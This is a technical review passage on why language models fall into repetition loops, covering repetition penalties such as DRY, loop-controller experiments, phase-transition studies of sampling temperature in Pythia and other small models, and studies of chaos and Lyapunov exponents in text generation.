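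| Penalty added to top-p 0.9 | Size of the penalty in a loop | Sentences and snippets still locked, by model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71–100% |
| Presence penalty | Fixed | 19–100% |
| Frequency penalty, last 64 tokens | Grows, then stops | 15–99% |
| Frequency penalty, whole context | Grows with every copy | 0% |

A frequency penalty grows in proportion to how often a token has appeared. When it covers the whole context, it eventually overcomes any loop whose gap has levelled off, but it also pushes down common words that the text needs, such as "the".

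DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is designed to avoid this by penalising repeated passages instead of repeated words. It is popular with people who run models on their own computers. If the next token would extend an exact match of M tokens with earlier text, where M is at least 2, DRY subtracts 0.8 × 1.75^(M−2) from its logit. The penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens and about 70 for ten. To protect formatting, matches stop at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. JSON contains one of these every few tokens, so its matches stay short and the penalty stays small.

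Chen and Wang tested this weakness by inserting a colon after every few tokens of ordinary sentences. They looked only at sentences that had locked under top-p alone. With a colon after every six tokens, the penalty can't exceed 4.3, and 61 percent of the sentences stayed locked under DRY. With a colon after every eight, the penalty can reach 13.1, and only 0.2 percent stayed locked. When they inserted semicolons, which don't limit DRY's penalty, none of 2,843 sentences stayed locked. The wording was otherwise the same, so the limit on the penalty is very likely what kept the loops going.

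Their fix adds a penalty that triples each time the same continuation recurs after the same 24 tokens, whatever the punctuation. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, it cut loops from 167 under DRY to 34, and loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to zero.

Penalties also suppress repetition that a text needs. DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, probably because derivations reuse the same expressions. The new penalty used alone did not cause this loss, and only one of the 1,800 texts looped to the limit. When users asked for verbatim repetition, both DRY and the combination of the two penalties reduced the share of successful answers from over 90 percent to about 10 percent.

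Another common version of the penalty divides positive logits by a constant and multiplies negative ones by it. Its strength depends on where zero falls on the logit scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the original probabilities unchanged, but with a constant of 1.2, it increases the reduction for a logit of 3 from 0.5 to 2.2. In Farid's GPT-2 tests, this penalty removed the loops but made 73 percent of the texts incoherent by an automatic measure. Chen and Wang had better results on Qwen3-4B with a milder constant of 1.1. The model produced more valid JSON than it did under DRY, though 22 of 360 texts still looped until they reached the length limit.

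### Why loop controllers fall short

If randomness in sampling can push text out of a loop, software could detect the loop and increase the randomness. Farid tested three versions of this idea on GPT-2 and compared them with sampling at a fixed temperature, which produced coherent text only within a narrow range of temperatures. The best fixed temperature, 0.8, produced coherent text 82 percent of the time, again by automatic measures.

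One controller raised the temperature when a loop began, just enough to give a 90 percent chance of leaving the loop within a cycle, and then lowered it back to 0.3. Exact loops fell from 68 to 6 percent of texts, but the other 94 percent still repeated more four-token sequences than 95 percent of human texts do. Without the controller, the 32 percent of texts that didn't loop were all repetitive in this way too, so the controller only replaced one kind of failure with another.

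A rollback controller deleted the loop, banned its first token at that position and sampled again at T = 0.5. It removed every exact loop, but 91 percent of the texts remained repetitive. The last controller adjusted the temperature after each token, raising it when recent text repeated itself and lowering it when the text became too surprising. It found the right range of temperatures without a search, but the share of its texts that were coherent ranged from 21 to 83 percent. The highest share fell to 82 percent, the same as for the best fixed temperature, when Farid left out three prompts he had used to tune the controller.

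According to Farid, the controllers change the noise, but the trap is stored in the context. This fits the temporary rise in temperature. After the text leaves a loop, the repeated phrases stay in the context and remain more probable, so the text can easily return to them when the temperature drops again. The explanation fits rollback less well, because rollback deletes the repeated phrases. The repetition that remained after rollback must have another source, perhaps the earlier text or the low temperature. Farid suggests editing the network's stored record of the context or its internal activity instead, but has tested neither.

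Training can change how a model responds to the copies. Xu and colleagues continued training their model on a mixture of normal text and repeated sentences. On the repeated sentences, they taught it to give each token half the probability it had in the previous copy, so that 0.8 would fall to 0.4 and then 0.2. The method, called DITTO, reversed self-reinforcement, so probabilities dropped quickly as copies accumulated. Under greedy decoding, the share of repeated sentences fell from 14.5 to 2.9 percent, and the model also became slightly better at predicting human text.

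Repeats still made up 22 percent of four-word sequences, compared with 44 percent before and 1.1 percent in human text. How often a model repeats itself must therefore depend on more than self-reinforcement. Results from unlikelihood training, the earlier method that penalises repeated tokens, also support this. It reduced repeats to 7.6 percent in the same tests, although the probability of a pasted sentence still rose with almost every copy.

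## Temperature experiments: is coherent text on a boundary between repetition and noise?

Small models repeat themselves at low temperatures and write nonsense at high ones, with readable text somewhere in between. Several researchers have treated this as a physics problem, asking whether the change is gradual or sharp, like the melting of ice. Some conclude that it is sharp, and that both the most natural model text and human language are at the boundary.

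### Phase transitions and critical points

A phase transition is a sharp change in the large-scale behaviour of a system as a control parameter, such as temperature, varies. For example, the atoms in iron act as tiny magnets. Below about 770 °C they line up, so a piece of iron can be magnetic as a whole. Above that temperature their directions are disordered and the magnetism disappears.

A transition is sharp if some quantity jumps or becomes infinite in the limit of infinite size. In any finite piece of iron, every average changes smoothly with temperature, but the change becomes steeper in larger pieces. A change that stays smooth even in the infinite limit is called a crossover. For generated text, size means length, so an experiment has to compare texts of different lengths to tell the two apart.

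A fast change with temperature is not enough to show a phase transition. In the imaginary vocabulary with one sensible token and 49,999 senseless ones, the chance of drawing the sensible token falls from 98.5 percent at T = 1 to 3.5 percent at T = 2. This change happens within a single draw. If the draws are independent, it does not get steeper as the text gets longer, so it is a crossover.

At some phase transitions, correlations fall off so slowly with distance that they have no typical range. Such a transition is a critical point. Iron has one at the temperature where its magnetism disappears, whereas the melting of ice is a sharp transition without one. The usual measure is the two-point correlation. For a property A, such as being a proper noun, and two words at a distance of d words, it is

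C(d) = P(both words have A) − P(the first has A) × P(the second has A)

If 10 percent of words are proper nouns, two unrelated words will both be proper nouns 1 percent of the time. If two words 50 apart are both proper nouns 3 percent of the time, then C(50) = 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02.

In a disordered phase, the correlation usually decays exponentially with distance d. In an ordered phase, it levels off above zero. At a critical point, it follows a power law, d^(−η), so it shrinks by the same factor every time d grows tenfold. The table gives an invented example of each, with every correlation starting near 1.

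| Pattern | Formula | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | e^(−d/50) | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.000000002 |
| Power law | d^(−0.2) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Levelling off | 0.3 + 0.7 e^(−d/50) | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Exponential decay is easy to recognise in long texts, but a slow power law can be hard to distinguish from a correlation that levels off, because the two examples differ by only 0.05 even at a distance of 1,000.

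### Text as a sequence of word classes

Nakaishi and colleagues make the most thorough case for a phase transition. They sampled text from Pythia-160M at temperatures from 0.1 to 2, starting from an empty prompt and without top-k or top-p sampling. They collected 10,000 texts for each temperature and length, and 160,000 for the correlation curves. A program then replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "The first time I saw the film." became determiner, adjective, noun, pronoun, verb, determiner, noun, punctuation. This left only 18 tags, few enough to estimate correlations reliably. The main results concern proper nouns, which contributed most to the correlation.

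At T = 0.4, the correlation between proper nouns levelled off above zero. At T = 1, it decayed as a power law with an exponent η of about 0.2, like the one in the table. At T = 1.6, it decayed clearly faster, although the data were not precise enough to show whether the decay was exponential.

To find where the behaviour changes, the researchers added up the correlations between all pairs of positions in a text of N tags:

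τ = (1/N) Σ C(t, t′) = N × variance of m

Here t and t′ are the two positions, and m is the share of proper nouns in a text. The second form makes τ easier to picture. If each word is independently a proper noun with probability 0.2, the variance of m is 0.16/N, so τ is 0.16 at any length. If instead half the texts repeat a sentence in which 40 percent of the words are proper nouns, and the other half repeat a sentence with none, the variance is 0.04 at any length, so τ = 0.04N, which grows without limit.

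In texts generated by Pythia, τ kept growing with text length at temperatures below about 1 and levelled off at higher temperatures. Nakaishi and colleagues take this as evidence that, for infinitely long texts, τ becomes infinite at a critical temperature near 1. The share of proper nouns at each position in the text also took longest to settle near a temperature of 1, and physicists expect this kind of slowing down near a critical point.

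The same pattern appeared in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and in small models of Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. It also appeared when the researchers ignored parts of speech and recorded only which characters were spaces. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the tagging program, which must assign a part of speech even to gibberish.

### Loops in the power spectrum

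The power spectrum shows what kind of order the low-temperature texts have. Let xₜ be 1 if word t is a proper noun and 0 otherwise. The calculation compares this sequence with a wave of frequency ω, measured in cycles per word:

f(ω) = (1/N) Σ xₜ e^(−2πiωt)

S(ω) = N × (average of |f(ω)|² − |average of f(ω)|²)

The averages run over many texts. S(ω) has a peak at ω if proper nouns tend to recur in step with the wave of that frequency. The line about schools in the United States takes up nine tags, including the blank line after it, so a text that repeats it has peaks at 1/9, 2/9, 3/9 and so on.

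At T = 1.4, the spectrum had a single peak at zero frequency, so the texts had no repeating pattern. At T = 0.6, it had many peaks, and they grew taller in longer texts. The number of peaks also grew in proportion to length, so Nakaishi and colleagues infer that infinitely long texts would contain infinitely many different periods.

The spectrum shows that low-temperature texts contain many kinds of loop, but not that the variety is unlimited. Loops with periods from 1 to 50 alone would produce hundreds of different peak frequencies, more than a text of 1,024 tags can separate. The count of peak frequencies would therefore rise with length even if the variety were limited, because longer texts resolve frequencies more finely.

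### Is human language critical?

The developers of Pythia published copies of the models from different stages of training, so Nakaishi and colleagues could see when the pattern appeared. After 16 training steps, τ hardly depended on temperature or length. Around step 32, the low-temperature texts were mostly repetitions like "the the the". By step 128, less than 0.1 percent of the way through the 143,000 steps, τ behaved much as it does in the finished model. The number of spectral peaks began to grow with length only around step 1,000, when the repeated passages had become more natural sentences, such as "You can use a button." The model thus seems to acquire long-range correlations before it develops its many loops.

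Neither effect appears in an untrained model, so the researchers argue that both come from the training text. They then took the same measurements on 160,000 texts from the Pile, Pythia's training data, and got curves similar to the model's at T = 1. They conclude that natural languages are themselves critical. They picture every way of generating sequences of symbols as a point in a space, with a surface separating the repetitive ones from the incomprehensible ones. In this picture, human languages lie on or near the surface, and changing a model's temperature moves it along a line that crosses the surface close to the language it has learned.

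As further support, they report that Pythia predicts the Pile best at T = 1. This is weak evidence, because training would produce that result whether or not the model has a phase transition. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, someone predicting its tosses will have the lowest average surprise by giving heads a probability of 0.6. A language model learns its probabilities at T = 1, so any other temperature should make a well-trained model's predictions worse.

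The agreement between the model at T = 1 and the Pile is more informative, but it has another possible explanation. The Pile mixes many kinds of documents: a news report may be full of names throughout, while a mathematics paper has hardly any. Such differences between documents would keep the correlation above zero at every distance, which would be hard to distinguish from a slow power law in texts of at most 1,024 tags.

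### Why other experiments find other temperatures

Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them*, compared the meanings of words instead of their grammatical classes. He prompted two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, with the opening of *Moby-Dick* and had them write texts long enough to compare words 6,000 apart. He represented each word by an embedding and measured how similar the embeddings were at each distance between words.

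He sorted the texts into states of matter. "Solid" texts are periodic, like a crystal. One of them repeatedly lists a man, a whale and a ship as things being devoured. "Gas" texts are nonsense in which similarity decays exponentially. Between temperatures of 0.7 and 1, he found "critical" texts in which similarity decays as a power law. He places the end of the solid state at about 0.8 for both models.

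However, the power law held only up to about 2,000 words. At a true critical point it would continue to any distance, so these texts are critical only in a loose sense. If Pythia's correlations also followed a power law for 1,000 words and vanished after 2,000, texts of 1,024 tags would look critical even though they were not.

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) covers much lower temperatures. Its method does not require knowing in advance what to measure. At each temperature on a grid, it scores how well an ideal observer could tell whether an output came from slightly below or slightly above that temperature, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always distinguishable). A peak in the score marks a temperature at which the model's behaviour changes quickly.

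With Pythia-70M and one prompt about measuring the drapes in a house, the score peaked at temperatures near 0.02 and 0.5. The peaks separate three regimes, which Arnold and colleagues call frozen, sensible and random. They say the change at 0.5 may be better described as a crossover. They found a similar change in a model that picks each word only by its overall frequency. Its words are independent of one another, as in the imaginary vocabulary with one sensible token.

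Bahamondes (2023), in *Study of the possibility of phase transitions in LLMs*, placed the transition in GPT-2 at a temperature of about 0.1. Mikhaylovskiy believes his own figure of 0.8 is more correct. Nakaishi and colleagues suggest that Bahamondes observed a different phenomenon.

| Study | Model | What it measured | Temperature of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakaishi and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Correlations between word classes | About 1 |
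| Mikhaylovskiy | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-Mini | Similarity of word meanings | 0.7 to 1 |
| Arnold and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Probabilities of 10-token outputs | 0.02 and 0.5 |
| Bahamondes | GPT-2 | Correlations between tokens and between embeddings | About 0.1 |

The lowest figures more likely have a different cause. Near zero temperature, a model always picks its top choice, but this stops being true when the temperature is no longer small compared with the gap between the two best logits. If that gap is 0.05 at some point in the text, the runner-up has a probability of 0.7 percent at T = 0.01, 8 percent at T = 0.02 and 27 percent at T = 0.05. The output then changes quickly around T = 0.02 only because two tokens were nearly tied. With another prompt, the closest pair would have a different gap, so the change would come at a different temperature. This fits the finding of Arnold and colleagues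 that the effect of temperature depended strongly on the prompt, with many prompts showing a change near 1, far below 1, or both.

Text length matters too. The typical loop in GPT-2 is about 20 tokens long and cannot fit in a 10-token output, so the change at temperature 0.5 cannot be the point at which such loops disappear. In longer texts, the temperature needed to escape a loop also depends on how many copies of it can fit.

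The two highest figures may be consistent with each other. Mikhaylovskiy tested temperatures in steps of 0.3, with ten texts at each, so he had no data between 0.7 and 1. He also identified the solid state mainly by a regular rhythm, whereas the total correlation τ can keep growing in texts that stay on one subject without looping.

Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, likewise report a transition at a certain sampling temperature. They rewrote the equations of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, as a physical model of interacting arrows. All these approaches borrow from the physics of heat, where the Boltzmann formula applies to the state of the whole system. The analogy is limited because a language model applies the formula only to the next token, given the tokens already chosen.

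Because of this difference, lowering the temperature can make the sampled text less probable. Suppose a model begins a two-word text with A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent of the time. After A, each of ten words has a probability of 10 percent. After B, one word has a probability of 90 percent. The most probable text starts with B and has a probability of 36 percent. At T = 0, however, the sampler always starts with A and produces a text with a probability of 6 percent. If improbable texts count as having high energy, as Arnold and colleagues assume, then cooling this model raises its energy, which never happens in a physical system in equilibrium. They observed such a rise at low temperatures in Pythia-70M.

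### Power laws without a critical temperature

Physicists first suspected that human language is critical because its correlations follow power laws. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) tests this reasoning on an artificial language in which every probability can be calculated exactly.

Each text in their language starts with one of 16 symbols, which serves as its topic. A rule replaces this symbol with two others, each of which is replaced by two more, and after ten rounds the text has 1,024 tokens. The researchers drew the probabilities of the rules at random and then kept them fixed. At each position, they computed the exact probability of every next token, applied a temperature in the same way as a language model's sampler, and drew a token. They used no neural network, so imperfect training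 could not have affected the results.

They generated 20 million texts at each temperature and measured the mutual information between the last token and the token r places before it:

I(r) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of symbols a and b, and P(a, b) is the chance that the earlier token is a and the last one is b. The result is the number of bits of information that one token gives about the other, which is zero if the two are independent.

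A power law fitted the mutual information better than an exponential did at every temperature tested. Higher temperatures weakened the correlation and made it fall more steeply, but the change was smooth and no temperature stood out. The correlation never levelled off. Other versions of the grammar, including some that forbade most combinations of symbols, gave the same result.

The shape of the tree explains why. Suppose two tokens are related only through their common ancestor, and the correlation keeps 90 percent of its strength at each step along the branches. Tokens about 4 places apart in the text are typically 4 steps apart on the tree, so their correlation is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. Tokens 1,000 places apart are only about 20 steps apart, so their correlation is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. Each doubling of the distance adds two steps and multiplies the correlation by 0.81, and a decline by the same factor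 with every doubling is a power law. If the influence had to pass from each token to the next, losing 10 percent every time, the correlation at 1,000 places would be about 10⁻⁴⁶.

Any text organised into chapters, paragraphs and sentences might show power-law correlations, so a power law alone does not prove that a language, or a model at T = 1, is at a critical point.

Kühn and Rosenow do not claim to have ruled out a phase transition in real language models. Their grammar has a rigid tree and cannot copy earlier text, and copying is what sustains a repetition loop. The grammar also failed to reproduce the levelling off at low temperature that Nakaishi and colleagues saw in Pythia, so that effect probably has a cause other than a fixed hierarchy. At high temperatures, the correlation soon became too small to detect even with 20 million texts, so some of the curves were fitted to as few as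 two or three points.

*Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) cites earlier simulations of less rigid random grammars, in which the rule for a symbol depends on its neighbours. These grammars did have a genuine phase transition, and correlations followed a power law across a range of temperatures below it. However, the temperature in these grammars is a parameter of the rules, not of the sampling.

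Whether Pythia has a true phase transition also depends on what happens in much longer texts than those examined in these experiments. A model whose context is limited to a fixed number of recent tokens cannot have a phase transition at any temperature above zero, because its long-run averages always change smoothly with temperature. A transition could exist only if the context grew with the text.

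Measurements of loops also suggest that a correlation that levels off in a text of 1,024 tags can't distinguish permanent order from long-lived loops. According to Farid, the median loop in Pythia-160M has an even chance of surviving 256 copies at T = 0.42, and 1,024 copies at T = 0.37. A text of 1,024 tags has room for about 50 copies, so at T = 0.4 most loops would outlast the text even though they would eventually end. The sharp change near T = 1 may be a crossover that looks sharp at ordinary lengths.

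### The temperatures that give readable text

Farid tested which temperatures avoid both repetition and incoherence in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, using 40 prompts and three 200-token texts per prompt at each temperature. A text again counted as repetitive if it repeated more four-token sequences than 95 percent of human passages do. It counted as incoherent if a separate model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 90 percent of human passages. Texts that passed both tests and did not end in a loop counted as coherent.

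| | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loops drop below half of all texts | T ≈ 0.43 | T ≈ 0.45 |
| Loops and other repetitive texts together drop below half | T ≈ 0.67 | T ≈ 0.72 |
| Incoherent texts rise above half | T ≈ 0.88 | T ≈ 0.86 |
| Share of coherent texts at T = 0.8, the best setting | 82% | 71% |
| Prompts with no coherent temperature | 2 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Text was coherent only in a narrow range of temperatures. At T = 0.6 and at T = 0.9, fewer than a quarter of the texts were coherent. A typical prompt produced coherent text at only two of the twelve temperatures tested. For the prompts in the last row, the texts went from repetitive to incoherent as the temperature rose, and none of the temperatures tested avoided both failures. Larger models produced mostly coherent text over a wider range. Pythia-160M did so only at T = 0.8, while the versions with 410 million and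 one billion parameters did so from 0.7 to 0.9.

The labels are crude. By design, about 5 percent of human passages fail the test for repetition and 10 percent fail the test for coherence, so human writing would score about 85 to 90 percent. GPT-2 comes close at 82 percent, although readers could still tell its writing from a person's over several paragraphs. Making the limit on surprise stricter or looser moved the best temperature between 0.7 and 0.8 but did not widen the band.

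These results do not fit well with the idea that the best text appears at the critical point. Nakaishi and colleagues place that point near T = 1, where most of Farid's texts from the same model were already incoherent. But Nakaishi and colleagues tested how well the model predicts human text, so the model never had to continue from its own mistakes. When the model generates its own text, a temperature slightly below 1 makes those mistakes rarer. For small models, then, readable text seems to lie below the proposed boundary.

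A reasoning model has a similar band. Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B the first 18 problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, with 1,024 tokens to work out each answer.

| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 18 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 4 |

The best result came at 0.6, the temperature that Qwen's developers recommend, but with 18 problems this is only suggestive. The results at 0.4 and 0.6 differ by one problem, and the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could easily be chance (p = 0.09). The difference between 0.6 and 1.0 is just significant (p = 0.04) if one ignores that Farid compared several temperatures.

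At low temperatures, the model failed by rethinking endlessly rather than by looping exactly. When Farid switched off the reasoning, the model never looped and solved between 42 and 48 percent of 20 problems at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.0. The lower edge of the band therefore appeared only when the model wrote at length.

### From small models to chat models

Nearly all these measurements come from base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Phi-3-Mini is an exception, and Mikhaylovskiy found its transition at about the same temperature as Qwen2.5-1.5B's, a base model. But he asked Phi-3-Mini to continue a novel, which is not how people usually use a chat model.

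The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, advise a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs", as Farid notes. This is indirect evidence that both failures also occur in a model hundreds of times the size of Pythia-2.8B. Chen and Wang's tests of Qwen3-4B also suggest that lower temperatures promote repetition, since raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 more than halved the number of looping texts.

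The exact temperatures are unlikely to carry over to other models, because the effect of temperature depends on the size of a model's logits. If further training doubled every logit, the model at T = 2 would behave exactly as it had at T = 1 before. Training that makes a model more confident therefore raises the whole range of temperatures that produce coherent text. Most deployed systems also use top-p or top-k sampling, which these experiments deliberately left out. Excluding unlikely tokens in this way can keep text coherent at much higher temperatures, but it can also remove the tokens that would let the model leave a loop.

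Nakaishi and colleagues argue that text generated away from the critical point stays natural only up to a certain length. They suggest that in models with large context windows, this length may exceed anything users normally ask for, which would explain why some modern models rarely repeat themselves even at temperatures far below 1. They did not measure the length. If they are right, a chat model that doesn't seem to loop in a one-page answer could still loop in a book-length text at the same temperature.

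## Perturbation experiments: is text generation chaotic?

Perturbation experiments change a model's input very slightly and compare the output with that of an undisturbed run. A verbatim loop with a large logit gap should survive such a change, because the most likely token at each step stays the same. In a chaotic system, the difference would grow until the two runs had little in common.

In mathematics, a chaotic system is extremely sensitive to tiny differences, although it stays within bounds and may follow fixed rules. People also call text "chaotic" when it is random, because the sampler draws tokens by chance, or when it is incoherent, like the word salad produced at high temperatures. Sensitivity, randomness and incoherence are independent properties. Greedy decoding involves no chance, but it could still turn two nearly identical inputs into unrelated but readable essays.

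### The Lyapunov exponent

The usual measure of sensitivity is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical runs separate:

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (|δ₀| → 0) (1/t) ln(|δₜ| / |δ₀|)

Here δ₀ is the initial difference between the runs, and δₜ is the difference after t steps. Small differences grow exponentially if λ is positive and shrink toward zero if it is negative.

One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part of the result. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.2 again. Starting from 0.201, it gives 0.402, 0.804, 0.608 and 0.216. The difference has grown from 0.001 to 0.016 in four steps, so λ = ¼ ln 16, or about 0.69. After eight steps the difference is 0.256, and the two sequences no longer resemble each other. Starting the sequences a thousand times closer together would delay this by only about ten steps.

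A chaotic system must also stay within bounds. The gap between two savings accounts with different starting balances and the same interest rate grows exponentially, but this isn't chaos because the balances grow without limit.

### A disturbance that stays hidden

Ordinary text generation fits this definition badly because a prompt consists of whole tokens, so its wording can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) avoided this problem by perturbing the prompt's token embeddings, which can change by any amount. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model prompts such as a request for a technical review of interstellar propulsion, and used greedy decoding.

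In about 90 percent of the pairs, the two runs produced identical text at first and then diverged abruptly. While the text was identical, the disturbance was visible only in the network's hidden states, the numbers it computes for each token. The distance between the two runs' hidden states could shrink, which made the measured exponent negative. The texts diverged when the runs chose different tokens and each added its own token to its context.

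An exponential curve usually fitted these jumps poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also recorded the number of tokens before the first difference. They conclude that the model works near the edge of chaos, but acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of its overall Lyapunov exponent.

The strict formula can't give a positive exponent here because it takes the limit of a vanishingly small disturbance before the limit of long time. For any given number of steps, a small enough disturbance changes no token, unless two logits are exactly tied. Both runs then have the same generated tokens, so the difference can travel from the altered prompt to later positions only by moving up through the network's 28 layers, which are too few for growth that compounds at every step.

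How long two runs take to separate may depend mostly on how soon the text reaches a near-tie. Suppose a disturbance shifts the gap between the two best logits by about 0.01, and one position in 500 has a gap that small. The runs would then separate after about 500 tokens on average. With a disturbance ten times weaker, close enough ties would be about ten times rarer, and the runs would take about 5,000 tokens to separate. Under the doubling rule, a difference ten times smaller delays the separation by only three or four steps. Testing disturbances of very different sizes could distinguish these two patterns, but the main runs in *Chaos in reason* used disturbances within a factor of two of each other. Much smaller disturbances would have been lost among the rounding errors, and much larger ones would have changed the first token.

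Jaca and colleagues also limited the model's context to windows of different sizes. With a window of only a few tokens, the runs diverged almost immediately. With a medium-sized window, they never diverged, because the altered prompt left the window while the generated tokens were still identical. With a large window, they diverged after a delay. The disturbance therefore lasted only while the altered prompt was still in the window.

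Their other evidence is less direct. They plotted every pair of moments at which the hidden states were similar, and the plots contained many short diagonal lines, as plots of chaotic systems do. Each line marks two stretches of a run that resemble each other for a while and then diverge. But a text that returns to a subject and then moves on might produce the same pattern without being chaotic.

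### Sensitivity across layers

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, followed disturbances through the layers of a network instead of through the generated text. Their quasi-Lyapunov exponent compares a change made at layer m with its effect at layer n:

λ(m, n) = lim (|δₘ| → 0) (1/(n − m)) ln(|δₙ| / |δₘ|)

Li and colleagues altered single numbers inside a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2 model while it processed the sentence "Cats are animals". Early layers mostly shrank the changes and later layers mostly enlarged them. They interpret this as chaos in the deeper layers.

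This exponent measures sensitivity within one pass through the network, which ends after 40 layers. The layers also have different weights, whereas the doubling example applies the same rule at every step. The states themselves grew by about 8 percent per layer through most of the network, so a change that grew only in proportion to them would have a positive exponent. Li and colleagues define a second exponent for successive generation steps but don't report measuring it.

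In another test, they set the smallest 5 percent of the values in every layer's output to zero. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20 percent. They present this as sensitivity to initial conditions, but they changed every layer's output, not just the starting point, and a loss of accuracy doesn't show that a small difference grew exponentially.

### Feeding back an average instead of a token

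Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed the obstacle by changing what the model reads back. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a chat model with half a billion parameters, and each step worked as follows:

1. The model reads a fixed prompt, which tells it that it is talking with another AI, followed by a single embedding x.
2. It computes a probability for each of the 151,936 tokens in its vocabulary.
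3. The software samples nothing. It averages the embeddings of all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities.
4. The average replaces x, and the model reads the same prompt again with the new x after it.

The next input is F(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) eᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of token i and eᵢ is its embedding. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and another has 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the first token's embedding plus 0.3 times the second's. A tiny change in the probabilities therefore changes the next input slightly, even if it is too small to change which token would be chosen. To get a readable text, Jones recorded the most probable token at each step.

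The map differs from ordinary text generation, in which the context grows and the model reads back whole tokens, usually sampled at random. Farid calls it a deterministic version of generation, but it matches greedy decoding only as the temperature approaches zero, and only if the model sees just the prompt and its last token. The map is closer to Soft Thinking, a published method in which a model reasons with averaged embeddings, although the context still grows in that method.

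The study is also a single-author preprint, and AI agents wrote and ran the code under Jones's direction. Jones has published the code, and a separately written program gave similar exponents at the two chaotic settings where Jones compared the two programs.

### Why chaos appears at middling temperatures

The derivative of F describes how one step changes a small difference in x. It is a product of three factors:

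DF = (1/T) × Σₚ × J

- **J**, the network's Jacobian, describes how far the final hidden state moves when the input moves.
- **Σₚ**, the covariance of the token embeddings, describes how widely the likely next tokens are spread out. If several different tokens compete, a small shift in their probabilities moves the average a long way. If one token has nearly all the probability, the average hardly moves.
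- **1/T** multiplies the effect, so a lower temperature makes the probabilities respond more strongly to a change in the logits.

This form applies to models that use the same embeddings for input and output. For others, Σₚ combines the two sets of embeddings.

Temperature also affects Σₚ, and this effect opposes the first. Suppose only two tokens are possible, their embeddings are one unit apart, and their logits differ by 1. If the more likely token has probability p, the covariance is p(1 − p).

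| Temperature | Probability of the likelier token | Covariance | Covariance divided by T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

At low temperature, the covariance shrinks roughly like e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the logit gap. The same factor makes repetition loops hard to leave. At high temperature, several tokens have similar probabilities, but dividing by T weakens the response. In four long scans of different models, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, with periodic loops at some temperatures within that range.

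The network is also essential for cycles and chaos. If it passed its input through unchanged, and input and output shared the same embeddings, an energy function would decrease at every step, which would rule out both.

A single step that greatly enlarges differences isn't enough for chaos, because the next step may shrink differences in the same direction. In Jones's example of a stable eight-step loop, each step enlarges differences in some direction, by factors between 1.2 and 21, but every difference shrinks over the whole loop. Li and colleagues and Jaca and colleagues both report enlargement in individual layers, which isn't enough to show chaos either.

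### Loops and chaos side by side

Jones varied both the temperature and a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the network's hidden states at one layer. The main vector was the average difference between the model's states for eight philosophical sentences and for eight neutral ones. For each combination of temperature and steering strength, Jones usually ran the loop for 300 steps to let it settle, then followed two runs for another 300 steps from starting points a millionth apart. A setting counted as chaotic if the exponent was above 0.001 and the run didn't settle into a repeating cycle of 32 steps or fewer.

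Chaotic and periodic settings lay side by side, often in thin stripes. In the region Jones studied most closely, 30 percent of settings were chaotic. Of 192 such settings chosen at random, 143 were still chaotic after 100,000 steps, and nearly all of the rest had settled into loops. Jones picked this region because it looked interesting in earlier scans, so the 30 percent doesn't show how common chaos is in general. Over a much wider range of settings, about 7 percent were chaotic.

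The periodic settings provide unusually clear examples of attractors. At one setting, the model can settle into repeating either " is it" or a blank line and "The existence", depending on where it starts. Jones proved that both loops exist and attract nearby states, using arithmetic with guaranteed bounds on every rounding error. This proves that two basins exist at this setting, but basins in ordinary generation are still a conjecture. The proof covers only starting points within about 10⁻²⁰⁵ of each loop.

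Some loops became chaotic through period doubling, a well-known process. As the steering strength changed, a loop of three steps became one of six, then twelve, and so on. Each doubling took a smaller change in steering strength than the one before, and the last measured ratio between successive changes was 4.6688. In many simple equations, this ratio approaches 4.6692 (Feigenbaum's constant). A numerical artifact would be unlikely to match the constant so closely.

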